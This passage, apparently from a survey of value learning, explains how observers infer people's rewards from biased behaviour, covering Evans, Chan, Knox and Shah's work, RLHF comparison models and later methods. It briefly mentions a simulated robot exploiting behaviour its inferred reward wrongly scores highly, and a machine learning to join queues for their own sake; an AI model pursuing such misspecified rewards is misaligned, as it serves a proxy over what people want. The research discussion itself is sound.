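Evans and colleagues inferred a person's bias from their actions rather than assuming it was known. They described a person by five things: their rewards, their beliefs about the world, their type (consistent, naive or sophisticated), the discount rate k and the amount of randomness in their choices. Each had a uniform prior over a bounded range. The program divided the continuous quantities into a grid and calculated the probability of the observed actions for every combination of values to obtain a joint posterior over all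 five.

The test scenarios use a small street map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. Wanting donuts all along would not explain her route, because the other branch was closer to where she started. The program infers that her choices are either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them when she passed the store. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut store and reaches the cafe, as a sophisticated person would.

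When the observer is unsure what Beth knows, her detour could also mean that she was heading for the noodle shop along her route, not knowing it was closed. The posterior includes both explanations, and the more likely it is that Beth believed the shop was open, the more she probably likes noodles.

In a third scenario, the same person visits the donut store twice and the cafe once. A program that ignores time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and attributes the cafe visit to noise. The full program gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, because on that visit they took a longer route to avoid temptation. This probability rises if the program's prior makes high noise less likely.

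Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the cafe rated several explanations. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In the second, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations. Their three most plausible kinds of explanation matched the program's, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above time inconsistency for both. In the third, 54 percent of 50 people thought the walker preferred the cafe, compared with the program's estimate of 0.59.

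The third result is weaker than it looks, because its margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split, and because the share of people who give an answer is not the same kind of quantity as one program's confidence in it. Still, only about half of them took the most frequent choice to be the preferred one. The experiments also measure only agreement with human judgement, since nobody knows what an imaginary walker really wants. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard as a priority. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right that people share assumptions about each other's rationality, the experiments show that a short program can contain some of those assumptions.

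### When irrational behaviour is more informative

Chan and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating people whose rewards they had chosen, so they could measure how much probability the observer ended up giving to the true reward. They used log loss, the average of −log P(true reward), which is lower when the inference is better.

Chan and colleagues first used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They simulated people with each bias at many strengths, producing records of 3, 15 or 30 steps, and an observer who knew the exact bias used these records to update its beliefs about the reward. With enough data, every bias except the distorted valuation of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the observer inferred the reward better than from a perfectly rational person. Chan and colleagues had expected the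 rational person to be the easiest to infer a reward from. In the 30-step records, strong optimism led to the best inference, followed by underconfidence about outcomes and then Boltzmann noise. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

They found a similar result in a small grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards. A rational person walks around the hole to the larger reward whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0, so you can't tell from their path which it is worth. A person who plans five steps ahead goes for the nearby small reward whenever it is worth anything.

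The third environment was a driving simulator in which a car merges between two slower cars. The observer had to work out which of four weights the driver put on speed. An observer who learned nothing would have a log loss of 1.386.

| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity of inferred to true weights (1 = same direction) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

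Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed. More short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their driving revealed that preference. The similarity scores are somewhat inflated because Chan and colleagues started the search from the true weights to keep it from getting stuck.

They also proved that the difference can be as large as possible. Suppose one action has some positive reward and the other has none. A rational person always takes the first, so an observer learns only that its reward is positive. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with a probability that is different for every reward, so an observer who knew that probability exactly could work out the reward. Likewise, if a rational person waits for the meal every time, the observer learns only that θ is more than 1. If the impatient,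 noisy person waits 37.8 percent of the time, an observer who knows their β and discount factor can work out that θ = 4.

### The cost of assuming Boltzmann rationality

When Chan and colleagues gave the observer a Boltzmann model with β = 10 for every simulated person, inference was far worse than with the correct models, and the loss was much larger than any difference between correctly modelled biases. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior. On the ice, for example, a short-sighted person heads for the small reward because they can't see the large one, and the Boltzmann observer infers that the two rewards are worth nearly the same.

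The model of the bias did not have to be exact. An observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still beat the Boltzmann observer. So did one that assumed the wrong one of the two kinds of myopia (steep discounting instead of a sharp cut-off, or the reverse).

The snack and meal example shows why a rough model can be enough. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.7 instead of 0.5 infers θ = 1.46, and one who assumes hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 infers θ = 2. Both estimates are well below 4, but they still rank the meal above the snack, so an assistant that used them would choose correctly. Any assumed discount factor below about 0.79 gives the right choice. That range would be narrower if the alternative to the meal were worth 3.

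All of these results come from simulated people with one bias each. The experiments show how much an observer could gain from a correct model, but not how to find one for a real person. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly so that robots would learn more from them.

### Choosing the better of two options

Much of the data that developers now use to infer rewards consists of comparisons. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, a person sees two outputs or two clips of behaviour and picks the better one. A program then fits a reward function to many such choices. The usual human model is the *Bradley-Terry* rule:

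P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1, the same formula used for the snack and the meal. It doesn't specify how to calculate the score R. Most work on clips uses the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within the clip. This ignores the state the clip ends in, so a car speeding towards a brick wall scores well if the clip ends before the crash.

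In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people instead judge how good the decisions in a clip were. The *regret* of an action is the best value available in that state minus the value of the action, V(s) − Q(s, a). In their rule, R is the negative of the total regret over the clip.

Suppose someone who doesn't discount compares two one-step clips, one of a person joining the queue for the meal and one of a person taking the snack. Under partial return, they prefer the snack clip 73 percent of the time, because joining the queue brings no immediate reward. Under the regret rule, they prefer the queue clip 95 percent of the time, because joining has no regret and taking the snack has a regret of 3.

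If people follow the regret rule and the observer assumes partial return, the observer has to explain that 95 percent with immediate rewards. Since the snack is worth 1, the observer infers that joining the queue is worth 4 in itself. A machine trained on that reward might join queues for their own sake. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this confusion, which could occur in practice because many systems use human comparisons and assume partial return.

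Knox and colleagues tested which rule people follow by using a game in which the rewards were known. Players steered a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After learning the game, 50 people compared pairs of short clips and gave 1,812 usable preferences. The negative log-likelihood per comparison was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret therefore describes people's choices better, but much of what they chose remains unexplained.

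The regret rule also led to better rewards. When the program learned from small batches of the human comparisons, it reached near-optimal driving more often with regret than with partial return. Both rules did well with large batches, but Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data specifically to help partial return. Without that data, partial return had done worse than random driving.

They also compared what an observer could learn from unlimited data if people followed each rule exactly. If people compare clips by regret, the observer recovers a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. If people compare them by partial return, the observer may not. In a task that gives a reward of -1 per step until the goal, adding 2 to the reward of every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but a machine that now earns 1 per step will avoid the goal forever.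 Partial return can also fail when outcomes are uncertain. A gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10 is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, people who compare only outcomes and make no mistakes prefer winning to staying out and staying out to losing, so the observer cannot tell from their choices whether the gamble is worth taking.

The positive result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems about planners and rewards, because it assumes the observer knows the rule people follow. It also concerns the best policies in a single environment and doesn't show how the inferred reward would work in another.

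### What the evaluator imagines next

The regret rule assumes that people can recognise the best course of action, which is optimistic when the task is unfamiliar. Most later rules change the assumption about what the evaluator imagines will happen after the clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) adds the evaluator's estimate of future reward to the rewards in the clip, and shows that an observer can still infer the evaluator's goals if those estimates rest on false beliefs. *SP3O* (2026) uses a rule between partial return and regret, on the grounds that people extrapolate beyond a clip but may not know the best policy.

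Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, suggest that evaluators imagine what the machine they are judging would do next. A short road along a cliff, for example, is the better route for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver. To test whether such beliefs matter, they showed some participants a video of a self-driving car behaving well and others a video of it crashing, then asked both groups to compare faster and more cautious driving. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crashes favoured caution more (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video, and the analysis kept only answers given with extreme confidence. The study is reasonable evidence that beliefs about the machine affect comparisons, but it gives little indication of how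 much.

The rule people follow also depends on how researchers ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to follow a rule chosen in advance. Showing participants each clip's partial return or regret moved their choices towards the rule based on that number, as did training them to calculate it. Training in regret did not carry over to a new game, possibly because the calculation was tiring. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect in the same game, perhaps because people's choices were already close to the regret rule.

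These experiments had only nine or ten people per group, except for the one that displayed the numbers. But if changing the wording can change how rewards relate to choices, a model of human behaviour fitted to one questionnaire may be wrong for another, even with the same people and rewards.

It is less clear how much the choice of rule matters for language models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most training compares single responses, where the differences between the rules largely disappear. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the issue by comparing whole episodes, since the rules agree if two episodes start and end in the same states and chance plays no part. The rules do differ when people judge unfinished chains of reasoning. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), Kim, Cho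 and colleagues trained models with a regret rule for such steps and found consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and human preference data. These gains are only indirect evidence about how people make comparisons, because a rule can help training for other reasons.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Every model described so far assumes that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. But someone new to a film service may watch a bit of everything before discovering that they like thrillers, and an observer who treats those early choices as settled preferences will misjudge what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer about such a person when the person sees the reward of each choice and the observer sees only the choices.

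The weaker of their two assumptions about the learner is that the learner has *no regret* in the long run, meaning that the average reward lost per step, compared with always choosing the best action, shrinks to zero. The observer can then predict that the best action is whatever the learner did last. When there is only one state and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward lost by following these predictions is at most 1 more than the bound on the learner's own loss. With several states, the extra loss is at most the number of states.

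An observer can't count on learning more than which action is best. A learner who picks the same film every evening might love it and hate the rest, or might like all films equally. The learner has no regret in either case, so no method is guaranteed to tell the two cases apart, however long the observer watches.

The stronger assumption is that the learner makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that converge to the true values. The observer can then count how often the learner has picked each action and take logarithms, as in the snack-and-meal calculation. If the learner's total error over T steps grows no faster than √T, the observer's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the average error shrinks towards zero. The observer must know β and the sum of the rewards, and the learner must try every action. The guarantee is weaker when some actions are very rare. With several states,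 it applies only to Q-values, not to the rewards behind them.

Suppose a person who doesn't discount at first thinks the meal is worth no more than the snack, and discovers its true value of 4 after 20 choices. They wait half the time before the discovery and 95 percent of the time after it. An observer who pools the first 200 choices infers θ = 3.28, and one who pools 2,000 infers 3.90, because the early mistakes make up a smaller share of the choices.

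The effect of a lasting bias would not disappear over time. Both assumptions require the learner's mistakes to vanish or become purely random, so they exclude the person who never stops discounting at 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that even the Boltzmann learner is too capable in one respect, because it eventually estimates every value perfectly. They leave more limited learners to future work.

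### What a written model offers and what it costs

A model written by hand needs little data because people have already specified most of it. Evans and colleagues' program drew a tentative conclusion about someone's taste in food from three walks, whereas a model without temptation built in would need many more examples to learn it. A handwritten model also transfers to new environments. An observer who has estimated k from choices about lunch can calculate what the same person would do with any other delay, if that person discounts other things in the same way. People can also read the parameters, so they can compare k with values from psychology experiments or argue over whether this much impatience is a mistake that an assistant should correct.

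The main drawback is that somebody has to guess the right bias. More varied data expose some bad guesses. The hyperbolic discounter with k = 7/3 and the person with a constant discount factor of 0.5 behave identically when the meal is three steps away, but when it is one step away the first waits 55 percent of the time and the second 73 percent. Other errors stay hidden at every delay. For example, someone who values the meal at 8 but wrongly thinks the kitchen forgets half of all orders will behave exactly like someone who trusts the kitchen and values the meal at 4. An observer who never considered that the person might doubt the kitchen would infer 4, and an assistant relying on that estimate would give up the meal for something worth 6.

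Real people have several biases at once, and Chan and colleagues' equations don't specify how to combine them. For example, an optimist overestimates the chance of outcomes with high rewards. If that person is also loss-averse, the researcher must decide whether the optimism depends on the actual rewards or on the rewards as distorted by loss aversion, and the two versions predict different behaviour. Every added bias also gives the observer another way to explain the same choices. The amount of computation also grows quickly. With ten grid values for each of five parameters, a program like the one Evans and colleagues used must solve the planning problem for 100,000 possible people. Some researchers therefore write down only the parts of the planner they are fairly sure of and learn the rest from data.

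## Learning the planner with a neural network

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner from data, without specifying any bias in advance. They trained a neural network to turn rewards into behaviour the way a given demonstrator does, and used the network to infer rewards. They then compared the results with those they got by assuming that the demonstrator was optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

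The network had to plan, because what people do in an unfamiliar place depends on what lies several steps ahead. It also had to be *differentiable*, which means a program can calculate how a small change to any weight or input would change the output. *Gradient descent*, the usual method of training neural networks, uses this calculation to make many small changes, each in the direction that reduces the prediction error.

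### A network built to plan

Shah and colleagues used a *value iteration network*, a design that Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Value Iteration Networks*. Value iteration is the repeated use of the Bellman equation described earlier. On a grid, where a person can only step to a neighbouring cell, the new value of a cell depends only on the rewards and values next to it. Image-recognition networks do similar arithmetic when they slide a small window of weights, called a *kernel*, across a picture. Tamar and colleagues therefore gave each action its own kernel, slid the kernels across the grid, and kept the largest result in every cell:

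V_new(cell) = max over a of Σ wₐ(n) × [ R(n) + V(n) ]

The sum runs over the cell and its neighbours n. Gradient descent sets the weights wₐ(n), which act as the discounted probabilities of landing in each of those cells after action a. Applying the kernels once across the grid is one round of value iteration.

Suppose the queue for the meal is a row of cells, the meal at the end is worth 4, and the kernel weight for stepping forward is 0.5. The first sweep gives the cell nearest the meal a value of 2. The second gives the cell behind it 1, and the third gives the counter, where the person chooses, 0.5. The kernel weight represents the person's discounting. A network with only two sweeps would leave the counter at zero, as if the person couldn't plan that far ahead.

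Tamar and colleagues trained their planning network to imitate shortest paths on random maps with obstacles, then tested it on new maps. On 28-by-28 maps it reached the goal 97 percent of the time, compared with 74 and 77 percent for two ordinary image networks. The better of those two made slightly fewer errors on single moves than the planning network (0.09 against 0.11), but more of its errors were on moves that mattered for reaching the goal.

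The design uses the same kernels in every cell, although a step towards a wall has a different result from a step into the open. Tamar and colleagues found that during training the network compensated for this by adjusting an internal map of rewards, which it calculates from its inputs, so the rewards it plans with can differ from the ones it is given. In an interview with Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, Shah recalled working out the weights by hand to see why the network was learning so badly, and finding that the original design couldn't represent optimal planning on these grids. Adding a layer to the part that processes rewards helped a great deal. Even then, the network made only ten sweeps on grids 14 cells wide, which Shah thought was too few to plan optimally in every case.

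Filan also objected that many human biases are mistaken beliefs about the world, whereas this method gives the planner a correct map. Shah replied that a planner can distort a correct map before planning with it. The kernels can do this because they encode where each action leads. An overconfident person's kernel would put too much weight on the cell they are aiming for. But since the kernels are the same everywhere, they suit beliefs that are wrong in the same way everywhere. A mistaken belief that one particular kitchen forgets orders would be hard to represent.

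### Learning the planner from known rewards

Algorithm 1 assumes that the demonstrator plans the same way in every task and that the observer knows the reward in some of them. In the first stage, the network receives the maps and the known rewards, and gradient descent adjusts its weights until its policies match the demonstrator's, as measured by cross-entropy, the prediction error introduced earlier. The program then freezes the weights.

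In the second stage, the network receives a map whose rewards the observer doesn't know, along with a guess at the reward in every cell. Gradient descent then adjusts the guess, keeping the weights fixed, until the network produces the behaviour the observer saw. Researchers do something similar when they freeze an image classifier and adjust a picture to find out what a part of the network responds to.

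The snack and the meal show both stages on a small scale. Suppose the observer knows that in one task the meal is worth exactly 2 to the person and the snack 1, and sees them wait 32.1 percent of the time. If the observer also knows that β = 1, the only unknown is the discount factor:

2γ³ − 1 = log(0.321 / 0.679) = −0.75, so γ³ = 0.125 and γ = 0.5

The observer keeps γ at 0.5 and returns to the original task, in which the person waits 37.8 percent of the time. Solving θ/8 − 1 = −0.5 gives θ = 4, the true value. An observer who lacked the known task and assumed no discounting had inferred θ = 0.5.

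This worked with a single known task because γ was the planner's only unknown parameter. If β is also unknown, then β = 1.5 and γ = 0.63 explain the known task just as well, and they lead to θ = 2.67. But if the observer also knows that another meal is worth 6 and sees the person wait for it 43.8 percent of the time, only β = 1 and γ = 0.5 fit both tasks. A neural network has many more than two parameters, so it needs many more known tasks.

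The method also needs precise data. If the observer watched only 100 choices in the first known task, the person would wait about 32 times, but they might easily wait 28 or 37 times by chance. The observer would then estimate θ as 18 if the person waited 28 times, or 2.1 if they waited 37 times. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their program each demonstrator's complete policy. They say the method is easy to adapt to records of individual choices, but they didn't test how many choices it would need.

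The known rewards are themselves hard to get. Filan mentioned a trick from economics experiments, paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much to a person as one, whereas doubling an amount of money doesn't generally double its value to them. But this assumes that people treat probabilities correctly, and misjudging probabilities is one of the biases the planner is supposed to capture.

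### Starting from an optimal planner

Algorithm 2 does not need known rewards. A program that learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch could end up with a planner that minimises the negated reward, so Shah and colleagues added the assumption that people are close to optimal. Their program first generates random maps and rewards, calculates what an optimal agent would do, and trains the network to imitate that agent. It then freezes this planner and uses it to make an initial estimate of the real demonstrator's rewards. Finally, gradient descent adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

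In the example, the program would start with a planner that doesn't discount. If the data included only choices made at a distance of three steps, it would infer θ = 0.5 and fit them perfectly, so the planner would stay the same. But suppose the data also show that the same person takes the same meal 73 percent of the time at one step and 95 percent of the time when it is available at once. A planner that doesn't discount predicts the same rate at all three distances, so no single θ fits. Lowering the discount factor reduces the error, and only a discount factor of 0.5 with a reward of 4 removes it entirely. A policy on a grid provides this range of distances because it covers many cells, some nearer the same reward than others.

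In the final stage, only the small steps of gradient descent keep the planner near its starting point. Filan pointed out that the strength of the assumption therefore depends on the length of training and the step size, and asked why the program didn't penalise changes to the optimal planner's weights. Shah answered that starting from an optimal planner was the first idea to come up and had worked reasonably well, but agreed that a penalty would probably be easier to control.

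### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on random 14-by-14 grids. Each grid had seven cells with positive or negative rewards, and walls on at most half of the cells. A demonstrator could step in four directions or stay put, and might slip sideways on any step. The six kinds of demonstrator were an optimal one, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, a naive hyperbolic discounter, and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter. Each kind came in two versions, with and without Boltzmann noise.

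For each of the twelve, the program received 8,000 demonstrations, each one a complete policy for one grid. Algorithm 1 learned the planner from 7,000 of them, with their true rewards, and then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 used all 8,000 without their rewards, plus 7,000 simulated policies from an optimal agent for its first stage.

To score an inferred reward, Shah and colleagues worked out the best policy for it and measured what percentage of the maximum true reward that policy would collect. Positive and negative rewards roughly balanced, so a random guess would score about zero. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward, although it helped to know about smaller rewards on the way.

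The researchers tested the rival assumptions with the same kind of network, so that exact planning wouldn't give them an advantage. They trained this network on simulated optimal or Boltzmann behaviour instead of the demonstrator's own. The table gives the averages from the paper's appendix, along with separate averages for the demonstrators with and without noise.

| How the program got its planner | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
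|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann behaviour | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2, planner and rewards adjusted in turn | 84% | 86% | 85.0% |
| Algorithm 2, planner and rewards adjusted together | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, no network | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

### What learning gained

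On average, learning the planner gave better rewards than either assumption. But most of the gain over assuming optimality came from learning that demonstrators are noisy. Without noise, Algorithm 1 did no better on average than the network trained on optimal behaviour, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that the biases did little harm because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is. The joint training in Algorithm 2 likewise raised the average for noisy demonstrators from 47 to 86 percent and hardly changed the average for the others.

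The best evidence that the network learned something about bias comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters. Algorithm 1 recovered 98.5 percent of the reward for the naive discounter and 98.8 percent for the sophisticated one, while the network trained on Boltzmann behaviour recovered 77.3 and 74.5 percent. Even here, part of the gain may come from noise, because steep discounting shrinks the differences between options and makes the person's choices look more random. For the noisy overconfident demonstrator, learning recovered 79.2 percent, somewhat less than the 84.1 percent recovered by assuming Boltzmann rationality.

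Shah had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. Algorithm 1's advantage over the joint version of Algorithm 2 comes entirely from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. Across the other ten demonstrators, Algorithm 2 did slightly better, at 88.4 percent against 87.7 percent. Shah and colleagues think this is because Algorithm 2 starts with a planner that is nearly right for most of their demonstrators, whereas Algorithm 1 has to learn to plan from scratch. An obvious next step would be to combine known rewards with that initial planner.

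The paper is inconsistent about which version of Algorithm 2 produced which number. The main text describes the standard version as adjusting the planner and the rewards together, and reports that it recovered 86.2 percent for the optimal demonstrator. The appendix lists 86.2 percent for the version that adjusts them in turn and 88.5 percent for the joint version. The main text probably quotes the wrong column, since it also reports that joint training works better, which agrees with the labels in the appendix. The choice of version makes little difference to the comparison with the other methods.

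### What the approximate planner cost

A neural network only approximates planning. To measure how much this approximation hurts the inferred rewards, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with value iteration, slightly smoothed so that gradient descent could work through it. For the optimal demonstrator, the rewards they inferred this way achieved 98.1 percent of the maximum, compared with about 87 percent for the learned planners. They conclude in their abstract that this loss "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the planner.

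The paper's results don't justify such a strong word. The loss for the optimal demonstrator is about 11 points, while Algorithm 1 gained on average 10 points over assuming Boltzmann rationality and more than 22 over assuming optimality. A milder sentence in the body of the paper is more accurate. It suggests that the approximation cancels the gains from learning.

The exact planner also did badly on the full set of demonstrators, recovering an average of only 71.9 percent of the reward. It recovered 8.7 percent for both the Boltzmann demonstrator and the noisy overconfident one. The network trained on optimal behaviour recovered only 8.5 and 7.0 percent for these two, so the cause is probably a wrong assumption about noise rather than poor planning. Either learning algorithm would have been a better choice for someone who had to pick one method without knowing the demonstrator.

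Exact planning compares much better with learned planning when the demonstrators act without noise. In that setting the exact planner averaged 96 percent, nine points more than the best learned planner, even though it ignored the biases of five of the six demonstrators. At least on these grids, an exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions can beat a flexible planner that approximates. Without results from an exact planner given the right bias and amount of noise for each demonstrator, we can't tell how much the approximation reduced performance for the other eleven demonstrators.

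### Accurate predictions from useless rewards

Shah and colleagues also ran Algorithm 2 without its first stages, so that the planner and the rewards both started from random values. In addition to scoring the rewards, they checked how often each method predicted the demonstrator's actions on new grids, which had the same rewards but different walls. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator, in order of predictive accuracy:

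| Method | Actions predicted | Reward recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann behaviour | 59.8% | 73.9% |
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 61.3% | 87.3% |
| Algorithm 1 | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Algorithm 2, in turn | 62.8% | 86.2% |
| In turn, random start | 63.0% | −4.2% |
| Algorithm 2, together | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Together, random start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

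The method that predicted actions best recovered almost none of the reward, and the one that predicted them worst recovered nearly all of it. The two versions that adjust the planner and rewards in turn give a cleaner comparison, since they differ only in their starting points. They predicted actions about equally well, but one recovered most of the reward and the other scored slightly below zero. This result illustrates the impossibility theorem. A planner and a reward map that start from random values can settle on any encoding of the rewards that reproduces the behaviour, and an optimal planner that reads the reward map literally then goes to the wrong places. The inferred rewards look arbitrary, because learning the true rewards with the sign reversed would have produced scores far below zero.

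The exact planner's accuracy is low partly because several actions are often equally good, as Shah and colleagues note, and the planner cannot learn which of them a demonstrator tends to take. A network can, which improves its predictions but doesn't help the observer infer what the demonstrator wants.

In the appendix, joint training from a random start oddly recovers 2.6 percent, with the same margin of error, for all twelve demonstrators. Either the table contains an error, or the inferred rewards led an optimal planner to the same result whichever demonstrator the program had watched. Alternating between adjusting the planner and adjusting the rewards gives results that vary normally across demonstrators and never rise above zero, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the joint-training figures.

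### What Shah made of it later

By the 2020 interview with Filan, Shah had lost much of the original motivation for the project. It had started from the idea that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function, so the main task was to give it the right one. Shah was now fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work, and was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning very capable systems. Shah still thought that an assistant would have to infer what people want, but expected it to also ask questions, read, and check its plans with them, and to get much less than a fifth of what it needed from watching people act.

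Shah had also come to view Boltzmann rationality more favourably. Shah thought a useful human model has to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher probability, and the Boltzmann formula does both. Shah accepted that a system using this model would still interpret systematic mistakes as preferences.

### Successors

The paper lists three things that would strengthen the method: better differentiable planners, a way to learn in advance what human planners tend to be like, and data from real people. Later researchers have made progress on some of these, but the method's most direct successor drops the planner.

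In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of data as Algorithm 1, behaviour in tasks with known rewards, to train a network to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. In the example, if the training data pair a waiting rate of 32.1 percent with a meal worth 2, and a rate of 43.8 percent with a meal worth 6, a straight line between these points gives a value just under 4 for a rate of 37.8 percent. The program can make this estimate without an explanation of why the person waits so rarely.

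Schwarzer and colleagues reran the grid experiment with 30 trials, the original planner code and the same total number of demonstrations. For all twelve demonstrators, their method came close to the maximum and matched or beat Algorithm 1. So the policies contained nearly all the information about the reward, and Algorithm 1 failed to extract some of it. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the bottleneck is learning a planner and then searching backwards through it. But they also used a different kind of network, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from dropping the planner.

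They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm. In one test, the demonstrations were only gestures towards the place where an object should go, and the arm never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means the object is at its goal and 0 means it is no closer than at the start. A robot trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and three imitation methods scored zero or less. The method needs a lot of labelled data for such tasks. On a version with deliberately misleading demonstrations, it scored 0.78 after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, but 0.02 after training on 80 tasks with 100 each. The robot sometimes found behaviour that the inferred reward wrongly scored highly in regions the labelled states didn't cover.

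The guarantee that Schwarzer and colleagues prove for inferring the reward directly holds only if new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training data, with the same mixture of mistakes. The direct method also gives the observer no planner, which is at least an attempt to describe how the person decides, and which somebody could examine or apply in a new setting.

Better differentiable planners exist. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the original network never reached the goal in 35-by-35 mazes when the route took more than 60 steps. They attributed this to the fixed kernels and the small number of sweeps. Their version calculates separate kernels for each cell from the map, so walls and open floor can have different effects. When the route is short, training also compares the results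 of earlier sweeps with the right answer, which makes very deep networks trainable. With 5,000 layers, their network solved nearly all 100-by-100 mazes, including some that took 1,800 steps.

Nobody appears to have used this planner to infer rewards. It might narrow the gap between learned and exact planning, but it may need changes first. Wang and colleagues keep training stable by making the kernel weights add up to 1, like probabilities. A kernel with that constraint couldn't represent the person's impatience in the queue for the meal as simply as the single weight of 0.5 did. Even with a better planner, starting from random weights would leave no way to distinguish a reward from its opposite.

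There is also no sign that anyone has used the *meta-learning* that Shah and colleagues proposed. It would use data from many planners to learn what planners are usually like, so that a program could infer a new one from a few examples. This would matter in practice because no real person will supply 7,000 complete policies. The similarly named method in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) learns which rewards are likely across related tasks, and can then infer a new reward from one or a few demonstrations. However, it assumes that the demonstrators are experts, so it does not learn their biases.

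Other researchers have kept a learned component but specified more of the planner. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer what a driver fails to notice. They train one driving network on complete scenes and then delete objects from its input, since a driver who has overlooked a patch of ice drives as if the road were clear. As in the first stage of Algorithm 1, they assume the reward is known and estimate the bias. In a simple driving game with 1,000 simulated drivers, the method estimated a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. They model people as attending to whatever matters most for their plans, so the danger of hitting a parked car mostly outweighs any habit of overlooking one. They also applied the method to real traffic scenes, still with simulated drivers.

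Neither of the 2019 algorithms seems to have been tested with human demonstrators. In the closest work with human data, *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) choose a step-by-step planning procedure instead of learning the whole planner, and infer only each person's goals and how long they run the procedure. Their models did at least as well as Boltzmann models at inferring what speakers meant and at predicting moves in human chess games, and the inferred planning times rose and fell with measures such as the players' skill. However, the chess test measured how well the model predicted moves, which may not show how well it infers what people want, since the method that predicted best in the grid experiment recovered only 2.6 percent of the reward.

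## Cloning people who pursue known goals

If researchers assign people goals, they can learn from real behaviour how goals turn into actions. The most direct method is to record every action people take and train a reward-conditioned policy π(a|s, θ) on the records by behaviour cloning. To infer a new person's unknown goal, an observer inverts the policy to find θ. Algorithm 1 in the previous section works the same way but uses a planner instead of the cloned policy. Because the training data are labelled with the correct goals, a goal cannot be confused with its opposite.

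Suppose researchers turn the choice between the snack and the meal into a game, in which the snack is worth 1 point and the meal 0, 4 or 8. The players, who all discount at 0.5, wait for the meal 27, 38 and 50 percent of the time, respectively. A clone learns these three rates and nothing about discounting. A new player then waits 6 times out of 10. If the three meal values were equally likely beforehand, an observer using the clone assigns a probability of 64 percent to a meal worth 8, 29 percent to one worth 4 and 7 percent to one worth 0. The observer can do this without knowing why people wait so rarely. But the clone was trained only on queues of three steps, so if the kitchen speeds up, the researchers have to record people again.

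### Cloned partners in a shared kitchen

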